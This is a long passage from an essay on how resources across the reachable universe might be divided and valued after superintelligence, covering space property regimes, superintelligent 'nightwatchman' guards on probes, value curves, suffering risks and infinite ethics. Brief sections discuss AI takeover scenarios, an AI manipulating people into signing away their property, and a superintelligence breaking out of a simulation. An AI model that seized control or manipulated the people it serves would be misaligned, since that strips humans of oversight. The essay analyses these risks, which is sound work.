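The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes the opposite approach. *Star Wars*, an essay from Common Wealth, a think tank that wants space to remain a commons, describes the agreement's plan for an international regime to share the Moon's resources among all countries, however poor. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. Rebecca Lowe's proposal, which the Financial Times describes in *Lunar property rights*, falls between the two. People could hold plots on the Moon temporarily and under conditions, but could not leave them to their children, and their rent would go to a charitable fund. That could work on the Moon, where someone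 can collect the rent and evict a tenant who doesn't pay, but it would be much harder around another star.

### Why a generous share can cost little

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give several reasons to share the gains from superintelligence widely. One is fairness. If someone built a superintelligence, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share in the risk, so she should also share in the benefits.

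Sharing would also act as insurance, since nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence and most people would prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of everything. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. This argument is strongest before anyone knows who is ahead.

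Their last reason is that generosity becomes cheap when resources are vast. They imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output could give every person $40,000 a year. With 7.6 billion people, that would take output of about $6 quadrillion, or roughly six doublings of the world economy. If a state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1 per cent of its income, it would need to care about them only slightly to do it. Whether it gave 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent might not matter much, as long as it gave something.

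The argument is even stronger for stars. The reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ of them, so giving one to each of eight billion people would use less than one part in a hundred billion. Even someone who holds the total view would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this.

A total utilitarian who gave half the stars to people with other aims would lose half the value they could have created with all of them. The reasoning therefore supports a generous minimum for everyone much more clearly than an equal division. A minimum per person also needs a rule about who counts as a person, because someone who could copy their mind might otherwise collect a star for every copy.

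### Galaxies for everyone

The most detailed recent plan is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe what happens to the stars afterwards. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team left this material out of the main text because it feared Washington policymakers would find auctions for galaxies too strange.

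The plan gives everyone claims and lets people trade them, possibly after a waiting period that the supplement calls somewhat paternalistic. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, estimates each person's expected share at about one ten-billionth of everything within reach, which would be two galaxies by Ord's count. Owners would have to obey a few universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture, though the supplement says advanced AI might have to work out exactly what these rules cover. The epilogue mentions reserving a tenth of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically.

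The supplement considers handing out the resources in stages, with a tenth at once, another tenth after a century, another after a millennium and so on. Later generations could then correct early mistakes. But if ships have already left, a decision made on Earth has to catch up with them. For a ship travelling at speed v to a place r light years away, the message has to leave within:

r × (c/v − 1) years

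A ship travelling at 0.99c reaches a star 1,000 light years away after 1,010 years, and a message at light speed takes 1,000 years. People on Earth would have only ten years after launch to decide who owned that star, unless the ship waited on arrival. For a galaxy a billion light years away, they would have about ten million years. Handing out claims in stages would therefore leave ample time to think about distant galaxies but very little for the nearest stars.

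### Whether today's inequality would become permanent

Since owners could sell their claims for assets on Earth, people who were rich when superintelligence arrived could end up with most of the galaxies. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers gained control.

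People who can live as long as their energy lasts could live about a thousand times longer with a thousand galaxies than with one. More resources would therefore keep helping someone who wants as many years as possible, even after extra luxury had stopped mattering to them.

Expecting such a division could also make the period before superintelligence more dangerous. If wealth on Earth will soon buy galaxies, people have a reason to take reckless risks to get rich and to resist safety measures that delay their reward. The supplement recognises that people who expect bargaining power to determine their shares may spend the crucial years improving their position instead of reducing risk.

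In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the reader who estimated each person's share doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The arithmetic partly supports this. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion, enough to buy 20 billion galaxies at $25,000 each, or $50,000 for one person's share of two. But everyone in the scenario receives $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few people would need to sell at that price, although buyers would also be richer by then. Even if only a tenth of people sold, a thousand buyers who took all their claims would each have two million galaxies, while people who kept their claims would have two.

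One remedy is to ban selling claims, using them as collateral or leasing them for very long periods, much as many countries ban the sale of organs. This would prevent the worst concentration of claims. But it would also stop someone from trading two distant galaxies for a nearby star they would use, and if the owner left the galaxies unused, the starlight from them would be wasted.

Alexander thinks the fear of oligarchs is exaggerated. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes their victory as a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between total annihilation and unlimited abundance for all. Even if he is right that their victory is unlikely, a rule against selling could still be worthwhile, because it would be easy to adopt at the start and might be impossible to add later.

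Some people worry more about what ordinary owners would do than about billionaires. The same reader on the Alignment Forum objects that the plan would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replies that tolerating other people's values has worked better than fighting over whose are right, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change within a few thousand years. But a believer could ask an AI to keep the whole community faithful, and others might do the same to prove their loyalty. If that worked, a community could keep its original beliefs forever.

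### Whether anyone would honour the claims

Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that this whole discussion wrongly assumes property rights will last. They last only while someone with enough power upholds them, he argues, and a superintelligence would have more power than any court. The Aztecs' ownership of their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, makes the same point in a remark reproduced in *Dos Capital*, where he compares relying on legal ownership to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

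Lermen considers several ways claims might survive the arrival of superintelligence and rejects them all. An AI that respected contracts could persuade people to sign everything away. A group of AIs might respect one another's property but not human property, much as people do not consult dogs about territory. A superintelligence that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it appeared.

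Alexander agrees in the comments that nobody would own anything if the AI were misaligned. But he thinks an aligned AI might act like a good employee, following the company's published instructions and obeying the law. Governments and companies would then ask such AIs for advice, and the new order could grow out of the old one, with money still in use. He also thinks a chief executive would find it hard to change the instructions secretly in his own favour, because he would need the cooperation of many people who might refuse or go to the authorities. Another commenter asks whether it would be equally hard for the company as a whole to turn the AI against everyone else.

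Alexander's answer gives enough reason to plan for the division of space as one possibility among several, though it does not show that this possibility is likely. Lermen's point about power also applies long after superintelligence arrives. If settlers reach another galaxy, a claim issued on Earth will have no effect there unless something nearby can enforce it.

### A guard on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains why ordinary punishment would fail between galaxies. If settlers seized an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years. A response would take at least as long to arrive, and each neighbour would prefer to save its resources and let others respond.

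Contracts would be subject to the same delay. Suppose someone on Earth promises to run computers full of happy minds, and someone in the Andromeda galaxy promises in return to run copies of the person on Earth. The person on Earth could keep the bargain for two million years before learning that the other had cheated.

If attacking a star system is much harder than defending it, each colony might be safe from conquest without any central government. Forethought argues that a single colony could still harm others, or its own inhabitants, in three ways:

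- It could race to claim more resources and burn much of what it took.
- It could destroy everyone else, perhaps by triggering vacuum decay. Physicists do not know whether empty space is fully stable. If it isn't, a violent enough event might start a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle it meets.
- It could create suffering on an enormous scale while outsiders were unable to intervene.

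A tiny chance of failure in each colony would not be reassuring. If the Milky Way had 100 billion colonies, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of doing one of these things, about a hundred would do so.

Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state limited to protecting people and property and enforcing contracts. The supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario had mentioned the idea in passing, and *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had proposed a similar guardian as the centre of a treaty between the United States and China.

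The nightwatchman would keep enough of an advantage over everyone in its colony that nobody could remove it. To do so, it might have to watch the colony's industry and inspect any new superintelligence. It would enforce a few rules against stealing resources, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering, and otherwise leave people to govern themselves. It could also enforce contracts between galaxies and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects.

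The nightwatchman would spread by preventing any probe from leaving a colony without a copy of it on board. If the first probes carried copies and no copy ever failed, every later colony would have one too. But a single probe that left before the rule took effect could start a line of colonies without one.

### What its authors fear

The nightwatchman would be a form of lock-in. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people find a loophole or rewrite it. Forethought suggests that legitimate authorities could send updates, for example after a vote. But an update could take millions of years to reach a distant colony, and the nightwatchman there would have to be certain it was genuine.

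Identical nightwatchmen could also share a flaw, which would be disastrous because each would have overwhelming power in its own system. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. If each design independently had a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of ten designs had such a flaw would be 9.6 per cent. Variety might still be better for preventing theft or racing, since nine-tenths of the colonies would probably still have nightwatchmen that worked, but it would be worse for preventing vacuum decay, because one failure could destroy everything. The best number of designs therefore depends on which harm is more likely, which nobody knows yet.

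The third drawback is surveillance. The nightwatchman would need to detect secret weapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to disable it, which might mean watching every large factory. Forethought says no present government should have such power, and would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. That condition is demanding, because nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee for a much weaker AI.

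They also suggest that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to affect the others. Most lives might come after that point and so be free of surveillance, but nothing would then protect people from cruelty inside their own galaxy.

The proposal gives a reason to delay departure until people have chosen the code and tested the guard, and possibly until technology is close to its limits and the dangers are better understood. Preparing for a thousand years would put about one in five million galaxies out of reach. With a background risk of one in a million per year, the same delay would lose about 0.1 per cent of the expected future, so it would be worthwhile if the guard improved the chance of a good outcome by more than that.

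### Whether spreading out is itself the danger

Jordan Stone argues that settling more worlds would increase some dangers, even though many people see settlement as insurance against a plague or an asteroid that destroys one world. If a single reckless colony could destroy an entire galaxy or more, each new colony would add another chance of that happening. Ord has made the same point about vacuum decay. A galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face as much of this risk in one century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries.

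With a yearly chance u that any one colony causes such a disaster, and N colonies, the civilisation would last on average about:

1 ÷ (N × u) years

If u, the yearly chance that a given system causes a catastrophe, were one in 10¹⁵, the average wait for a catastrophe from a single system would be far longer than its star's lifetime. With 100 billion systems, the average wait for the first catastrophe from any of them would be 10,000 years.

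Nobody knows whether any such disaster is physically possible. Forethought, which draws on Stone's list of candidates, describes many of them as scientifically uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason to delay settlement if the delay could resolve it. Suppose there were a 10 per cent chance that unguarded settlement would destroy everything, and research could show how to prevent it. Under the earlier rule, that research would justify delaying settlement by up to 500 million years with no background risk, or by about 100,000 years with a background risk of one in a million per year.

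Stone's argument supports waiting for knowledge or reliable guards more strongly than it supports staying at home forever. If other civilisations are already spreading, one of them could trigger the same disaster, so human restraint would remove only the human share of the risk.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, was more pessimistic in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*. Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would gradually diverge in their bodies, cultures and technology until they could no longer understand or trust one another. No government could keep the peace across such distances, so colonies would have reason to arm and perhaps to strike first. Torres concluded that humanity should delay settling space for as long as possible.

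Ćirković replied in the same journal the following year. He agreed that planners should take the risk of great suffering seriously, but was not convinced by Torres's picture of a war of all against all. He thought the greater danger was that people would believe it and so delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. This fits his earlier view that a civilisation confined to one place is more exposed to extinction.

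Torres is right that distance makes trust difficult, but it also makes conquest difficult. If Sandberg is right that nobody can take a claim by force, a colony would gain little by attacking. It could still go to war out of fear if it believed that its neighbour wanted to destroy it or could do so by accident. Torres's conclusion therefore depends partly on Stone's question about whether physics allows one colony to destroy another across light years. If it doesn't, divergence looks much less dangerous and gives little reason for a long delay.

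Any agreed delay would also need enforcement within the solar system. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a complete Dyson swarm could collect enough energy in six hours to send probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies. One group that broke the agreement for a few hours could make the decision for everyone, so a ban on leaving the solar system would require much the same surveillance at home as the nightwatchman would conduct around other stars.

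## Whether more resources mean more value

Dividing up the galaxies would matter little unless more galaxies made the future better. Bostrom's argument needs the stronger assumption that value grows roughly in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well.

### Three curves and one choice

Suppose a civilisation settles N stars and uses them all equally well. The value of the result, V, could grow with N in at least three ways:

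- **Linear:** every star adds as much as the one before, so V = N.
- **Diminishing:** every star adds less than the one before, but the total still grows without limit. One example is V = log₁₀ N.
- **Bounded:** the total approaches a ceiling. One example is V = N/(N + K), where the ceiling is 1 and K is the number of stars that gets a civilisation halfway there.

Now suppose the civilisation can have half the reachable universe for certain, or a 60 per cent chance of all of it and otherwise nothing. With 10²¹ stars within reach, and the whole reachable universe worth 1 on each curve, the options compare like this:

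| How value grows | Half for certain | 60% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Bounded, K = 1 million stars | Almost 1 | 0.60 |
| Bounded, K = 10²³ stars | 0.502 | 0.60 |

On the logarithmic curve, doubling the number of stars from 10²¹ raises the value from 21 to 21.3, or about 1.4 per cent. The percentage depends on the zero point, which here is a single star. One galaxy of 100 billion stars would provide 52 per cent of the value of the reachable universe.

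Either option can be better under a bounded curve. With this formula, the gamble is better whenever K is more than twice the number of stars within reach. The civilisation could then never get near the ceiling, so the curve would be almost straight over the range it could reach.

Diminishing value strengthens Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed. By the earlier rule, raising the chance of settlement from 80 to 81 per cent is worth giving up about 1.2 per cent of the value of success. That would justify a delay of 62 million years on the linear curve and more than a billion years on the logarithmic curve, where losing about 45 per cent of the stars removes only about 1.2 per cent of the value. But a diminishing curve also makes the distant stars matter less compared with people on Earth, which weakens the claim that settling them should dominate our priorities.

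### What each curve costs its holder

On the total view and critical-level views, value rises linearly with resources as long as more resources support proportionally more wellbeing. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some minimum in each life. Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing, and many of them give extra people less weight as the population grows. Someone who cares most about knowledge, beauty or variety may also think that extra resources add less and less value, since a thousandth civilisation might add little that the others had not already discovered or made.

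A linear view can require extreme gambles. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live freely in our solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of producing a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value were proportional to the number of stars, the gamble would be worth ten quadrillion times as much as the utopia, so someone with a linear view would have to take it despite the near certainty of extinction.

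A logarithmic curve makes this gamble much less attractive, but it doesn't solve the general problem. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, someone is repeatedly offered an exponentially longer life in return for a tiny reduction in the chance of getting it. Suppose each offer cuts that chance by one part in a million. Even the logarithm of the lifespan grows enormously each time, so someone who values life in proportion to that logarithm keeps accepting. After 14 million offers, their chance of getting the long life is below one in a million.

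A ceiling on value stops this, but it makes a civilisation reluctant to take even small risks for huge gains. If K is a million stars, a civilisation with a trillion stars already has all but a millionth of the possible value. It should refuse a two-in-a-million risk of extinction, even for a billion times as many stars.

### No Easy Eutopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a civilisation could settle everything within reach and still achieve only a small fraction of the value that was possible. They compare each future with a "best feasible" one, the future humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. A "eutopia" has at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half.

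They define these fractions by gambles. Extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the two. A moral view is "easygoing" if a wide range of futures count as mostly great under it, and "fussy" if very few do.

On a linear view, the value of a future is roughly:

resources used × value per unit of resources

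A civilisation that settled all 20 billion reachable galaxies but got only 1 per cent of the possible value from each would do no better than one that settled 200 million galaxies and used them perfectly. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, as wealth does, with a few uses worth far more than almost all the others.

Their evidence includes a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. This is weak evidence about engineered minds, which could differ from ours much more than we differ from one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue, with less reliance on the data, that if someone merely thinks the best uses might be extraordinarily good, those possibilities will dominate the expected values, so the expected distribution will have a fat tail too.

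People could miss the best uses of resources without noticing, because everyone living in the resulting future might be content with it. If wellbeing consists only of conscious experience, a society devoted to art and friendship might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. But if wellbeing also requires knowledge and friendship, a galaxy full of blissful machines might be nearly worthless. Society could also give digital minds too few rights, or so many that they outvoted everyone else and built a future with little of what humans rightly valued.

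Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how such mistakes combine by treating the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average product is only (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth averages 0.73 but has a product of only 0.033. About one future in a thousand has a product above 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent have one above 0.24, half that value.

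The model shows how one failure could ruin an otherwise excellent future, but it doesn't show that the values of real goods multiply together. If the values of friendship and beauty were added instead, losing one would leave the value of the other intact. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a different objection, that a product of positive numbers can never be negative, whereas people could easily create a future worse than nothing.

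### Why a ceiling may not make a great future easier

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow class of bounded views, which put a ceiling on value, makes a mostly-great future easier to reach than linear views do.

If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, Earth's civilisation probably makes only a tiny difference to the total, because the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so on this view value is, in practice, linear in the resources our civilisation uses.

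The ceiling could instead apply to the difference our own civilisation makes. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5. If the view applies matching curves to goods and bads separately, then adds the results, one star system of equally intense misery is worth −0.5. If a civilisation contained one such system and filled the other 10²¹ with happy people, its goods would be worth almost 1, but its total would be only about 0.5. A second miserable system would bring the total well below 0.5.

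If the view subtracts bads from goods before applying the curve, a little misery hardly matters and many futures count as mostly great. But if a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled a million galaxies of misery, the total would be zero, the same as extinction. Adding one star system of common-sense utopia would then make this future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe, because almost nothing about the future would have changed.

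The best reply to Moorhouse and MacAskill uses their own definition of value. Many people would refuse to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. If they are right to refuse, common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.6 and is therefore mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but suggest that people underestimate how much better things could get because their expectations rise with their circumstances and leave them wanting more.

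That might explain the intuition away, but people can reasonably trust the intuition more than an argument whose linear version implies we should accept a 99.999 per cent risk of extinction. The argument also applies only to views that can rank every pair of prospects. Someone who thinks a happy solar system and a universe of engineered bliss are too different to compare can reject the whole scale. An easygoing view is therefore defensible, though anyone who states it as a formula has to accept an oddity such as the million cancelling galaxies.

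A low score on this scale also doesn't mean a future is bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as hollow or neutral. It could still be far better than the present world.

### How much say the linear view should get

Most people who think about these curves are unsure which is right. They can average the views, weighting each by how likely it is to be correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three equally likely views, one linear and two with ceilings. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others, so its average is about 0.53.

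This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill show why that is a problem. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was far larger than they had thought, which made the best feasible future vastly better on a linear view. If that future's score stayed fixed at 1, the score of everything else would shrink, including any good of a known size. The linear view would therefore lose influence over ordinary choices, even though the discovery had raised the stakes on that view.

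Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, reached a stranger conclusion in a 2014 LessWrong post. He started from Bostrom and Ord's idea that a person unsure about morality can imagine a parliament. Each moral theory gets seats in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

Suppose delegates for a linear theory and delegates for a bounded theory each hold 50 of 100 votes, and nobody yet knows whether the universe is small or enormously large. The linear delegates care far more about the large case, so they would give up all 50 of their votes in the small case for a few more in the large one. The bounded delegates care roughly equally about the two cases, so they would also expect to gain from the trade and would accept it.

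Cosmologists then discover that the universe is small. Dai uses a limit of roughly 10¹²⁰ computing operations, which is tiny compared with numbers mathematicians can write down. If the deal is binding, the linear delegates now have no votes, and the person should stop caring about astronomical waste. Dai did not fully accept this, because he found that he still cared.

One objection to Dai's argument is that nobody ever made the deal. The argument draws on updateless decision theory, under which people should follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their situation. Someone who rejects that theory has no reason to honour the deal. Even someone who accepts the theory need not give up on our universe, because its resources might be useful for influencing larger ones.

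Dai takes up that possibility in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). He considers the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a real universe. Some of those universes might have far more computing power than ours and be running simulations of it. A superintelligence descended from us could look for them and work out how to affect them, perhaps by finding a flaw in the simulation or persuading whoever runs it to let us out. The value at stake could be much greater than our own stars could provide.

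The most valuable use of the stars might then be to power the search, and if a small fraction of them were enough, the rest would add comparatively little. Success would depend more on careful reasoning, since a civilisation could misjudge which universes it could affect or how to value what it found there. Dai therefore wants to improve humanity's philosophical competence, and he would like advanced AI to help correct its users' philosophical mistakes instead of simply deferring to them.

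We have no direct evidence that any larger universe exists or that we could influence one. Dai considers whether his argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money by promising an absurdly large reward that is very unlikely to arrive. He isn't sure, but says we need only put ourselves in a position to find out what we should do. Following this advice requires us to give up fairly little, and for now someone who accepts the argument would do much the same as someone who wants to use our own galaxies well.

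### When settlement multiplies suffering

On every curve discussed so far, more well-used stars are at least as good as fewer. Tomasik (2011) argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that settling space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. He doubts that human values would control the settlement, but expects suffering to increase even if they did.

Some of the suffering could come from projects that many people admire. Tomasik (2014) considers plans to make Mars habitable for plants and animals, send microbes to lifeless planets and build virtual worlds containing wildlife. These could spread predation, disease and starvation to previously empty places. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) adds that misaligned AI could also settle space and cause suffering on a cosmic scale, so human extinction would not necessarily prevent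 such suffering.

*Omelas and Space Colonization* compares settling space to living in the city in Ursula Le Guin's story, whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child. It argues that the comparison is too favorable to space settlement, because the share of suffering would be higher than in the story. It also argues that more computing power would allow more suffering, and that no precaution could make the risk low enough.

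The disagreement is easier to see in a formula. Suppose a civilisation devotes a share h of its resources R to producing pleasure and a share s to producing pain, and each unit of resources can produce H units of pleasure or D units of pain. If pain matters w times as much as pleasure, the value is:

R × (h × H − w × s × D)

More resources multiply the quantity inside the brackets. If H equals D, and ten times as many resources go to pleasure as to pain, settlement is good when w is below 10 and bad when it is above 10. Doubling the number of stars would double the benefit in the first case and the harm in the second.

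Some suffering-focused views give pleasure no value of its own. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which people mainly want relief from needs and bothersome desires, so nothing is better than being perfectly content. On this view, a star surrounded by contented people is no better than an empty one, because there are no unmet needs in either case. Settling an empty star can therefore make things worse but not better. The obvious objection is that many pleasures, such as hearing an unexpected piece of music, don't seem to relieve any need.

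Views that allow for great pleasure can still count against settlement if they limit how good a future can be but not how bad. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. A chance of about one in 10,000 of the worst future would then cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future.

### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap?

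Shulman's argument that H and D should be equal is one of the main replies. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, he accepts that animals may feel pain more intensely than pleasure, but thinks evolution explains this. An animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating, so selection favored making injury hurt more than mating pleases. Designers of artificial minds would not have to copy that imbalance. If pleasure and pain both require awareness, memory and a link to decisions, they should need similar machinery.

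The writer Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain might be easier to produce. Stimulating a nerve can cause terrible pain, while intense pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman answered that this too reflects how animals' nervous systems evolved. Damage is easy to detect in one place, but a good outcome such as successful breeding is harder to identify, so pain evolved more direct connections.

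Knutsson (2017) accepts that engineered beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans do, but challenges Shulman's claims about energy and symmetry. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as one unit of pleasure or pain. Physical measurements can establish how much energy two experiences use, but not whether they are equally intense or whether one makes up for the other. Shulman acknowledges that the measurement involves moral premises, and says people can express a greater concern for pain through the trades they are willing to make.

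Even if Shulman is right about H and D, the balance depends on h, s and w. Another commenter on his post thinks h and s might rise together, because a group that wanted to create pleasure would be an easy target for rivals who threatened to create pain unless it gave up resources. The commenter expects ordinary competition to leave little pleasure or pain, since groups that spent all their resources on reproduction would outgrow those that spent them on pleasure.

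Tomasik thinks people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue settlement in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering, rather than try to stop it. He also thinks they should work to make the future more humane if settlement happens. If value is proportional to resources, giving up a thousandth of the stars in exchange for those safeguards would lose a thousandth of the value, so supporters of settlement could offer a generous bargain.

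### If the universe is infinite

All these calculations assume that the total value is finite. But space may go on forever, in which case there are probably already infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones.

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom examines what follows if the universe is infinite. In a finite universe, helping a thousand people adds the same amount of value however many others exist. In an infinite universe full of happy people, the total is infinite whether or not we help anyone, and it would still be infinite if we settled a supercluster and added 10³⁸ lives. A theory that ranks actions by total value would therefore rank none above any other, a threat Bostrom calls "infinitarian paralysis".

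If infinitely many people are happy and infinitely many are miserable, their wellbeing may have no definite total. Suppose each happy person has a wellbeing of +1 and each miserable person has −1. We can count everyone exactly once and still get different totals. Pairing each happy person with a miserable one gives 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. Grouping two happy people with each miserable one gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit.

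One repair is to ignore everything that is the same in both outcomes and add up only the differences. If we can affect only the 20 billion galaxies within reach, the differences are finite and settling a supercluster counts in full. But the method fails if there is any chance of affecting infinitely many people. A tiny chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value, and so does a chance a million times larger, so the method can't rank one above the other. We can't easily rule out such a chance, because dark energy might weaken enough to remove the limit on our reach, or our choices might be evidence about what infinitely many copies of us will do.

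Another repair, expansionism, treats the universe as the limit of larger and larger bounded regions. It adds up the value inside a sphere growing from some starting point and checks which outcome stays ahead. A commenter in the discussion under *On infinite ethics* offers it as a way to handle space with no edge. Expansionism can rank many infinite worlds, but it makes location matter. If an endless row of equally happy people, each one light year from the next, moved to half that spacing, every sphere would contain twice as many people. The world would then count as better even though the same people had the same lives.

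A ceiling on the value of the universe doesn't help. If the universe is very large but finite, each extra unit of resources adds almost the same value over the range we can affect. But if it contains infinitely many good lives, its value is already at the ceiling and nothing we do can add to it. A ceiling on the difference we make avoids this problem, but it brings back the oddities that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe.

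Giving less weight to people who are further away can also make the total finite, but it treats a person's location as a reason to care less about them. It could greatly reduce the stakes of settling space too. Tarsney and Wilkinson explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mostly determine what is best to do, rests on the vast number of people who might live across the accessible universe. If the weight halved every 100 million light years from Earth, all 20 billion reachable galaxies together would count for only about as much as 80,000 galaxies near Earth.

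## What the arguments imply for AI safety priorities

If a misaligned AI took over and settled the stars, the loss would depend on how much better people would have used the same resources.

### What a misaligned AI's future might be worth

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a wide range of outcomes that could follow an AI takeover. The AI might turn galaxies into something worthless, such as paperclips, or into simulations in which it tortured its enemies. It might also build an AI civilisation that flourished on its own terms, which people could regard as good even if they found it alien. If it cared somewhat about humanity, it might take over without violence, leave people a self-governing society on Earth and keep everything outside the solar system.

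People who believe that the best uses of resources are rare, as *No Easy Eutopia* argues, will expect an AI with accidental goals to miss nearly all of them. Someone who thinks an AI's own experiences could matter as much as ours may expect a much smaller loss.

To see how much this disagreement matters, let a good human-led future be worth 1 and the AI's future be worth a. If q is the chance that people stay in control, the expected value of the future is:

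q + (1 − q) × a

The earlier trade-off rule then gives the longest delay worth accepting to raise q from 80 to 81 per cent, if there is no background risk:

| Value of the AI's future | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| As bad as ours is good (−1) | 161 million years |
| Worthless (0) | 62 million years |
| Half as good as ours (0.5) | 28 million years |
| Nine-tenths as good (0.9) | 5 million years |

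Even if an AI that took over would do nine-tenths as well as people, the galaxies lost through delay would not be a reason to hurry. A delay of a few years would matter in this calculation only if the AI's future were almost exactly as valuable as the human one. The case for preventing a takeover would then rest on what would happen to people on Earth.

A misaligned AI could also be worse than an asteroid that wiped us out. On Finnveden's figures, about a third of the value would survive our extinction if other civilisations used the territory we left half as well as we would have. A misaligned AI that settled the territory would keep them out, so none of the value would survive if the AI did nothing worthwhile there.

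### Whether survival should come first

Bostrom concluded in 2003 that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their priorities "one, two, three and four". In *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead agreed that the size of the future makes lasting effects more important than faster development. But he argued that survival is only one way to change the course of the future, and that the same reasoning applies to any improvement that lasts long enough.

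For example, a reform that made the future 1 per cent better at every later time would be worth as much as raising an 80 per cent chance of survival to 80.8 per cent. Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers permanent and drastic losses, so Beckstead's adjustment matters most for smaller improvements, which the slogan leaves out.

It is hard to make improvements to institutions or values last. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), points out that an improvement has to persist, and that it must not be one the world was about to make anyway. Preventing extinction meets both conditions unusually well, because an extinct civilisation cannot recover and a surviving one might continue for a very long time. By contrast, a later government can repeal a good constitution, and a country that fails to adopt one this century may do so in the next. If a reform made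 life 1 per cent better for 10,000 years of a billion-year future, it would add only one part in ten million to the total. Tarsney therefore thinks that reducing existential risk may do more good than reforming institutions or values.

MacAskill replies that advanced AI could make institutions and values last much longer, because people could use it to carry out binding commitments indefinitely. There may also be more to gain from improving the future than from making survival more likely. If humanity had an 80 per cent chance of survival but would achieve only a fifth of the possible value, the expected value would be 16 per cent of what is possible. Removing all the risk would raise it to 20 per cent, while doubling the value achieved would raise it to 32 per cent.

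Even if the future could be better, people may not know how to improve it, and MacAskill says the case for trying depends on finding concrete actions that work. He suggests, for example, putting expiry dates on new laws about AI rights and space resources, since nobody yet knows the right rules. He cites the precedent of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and negotiated permanent ones later, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

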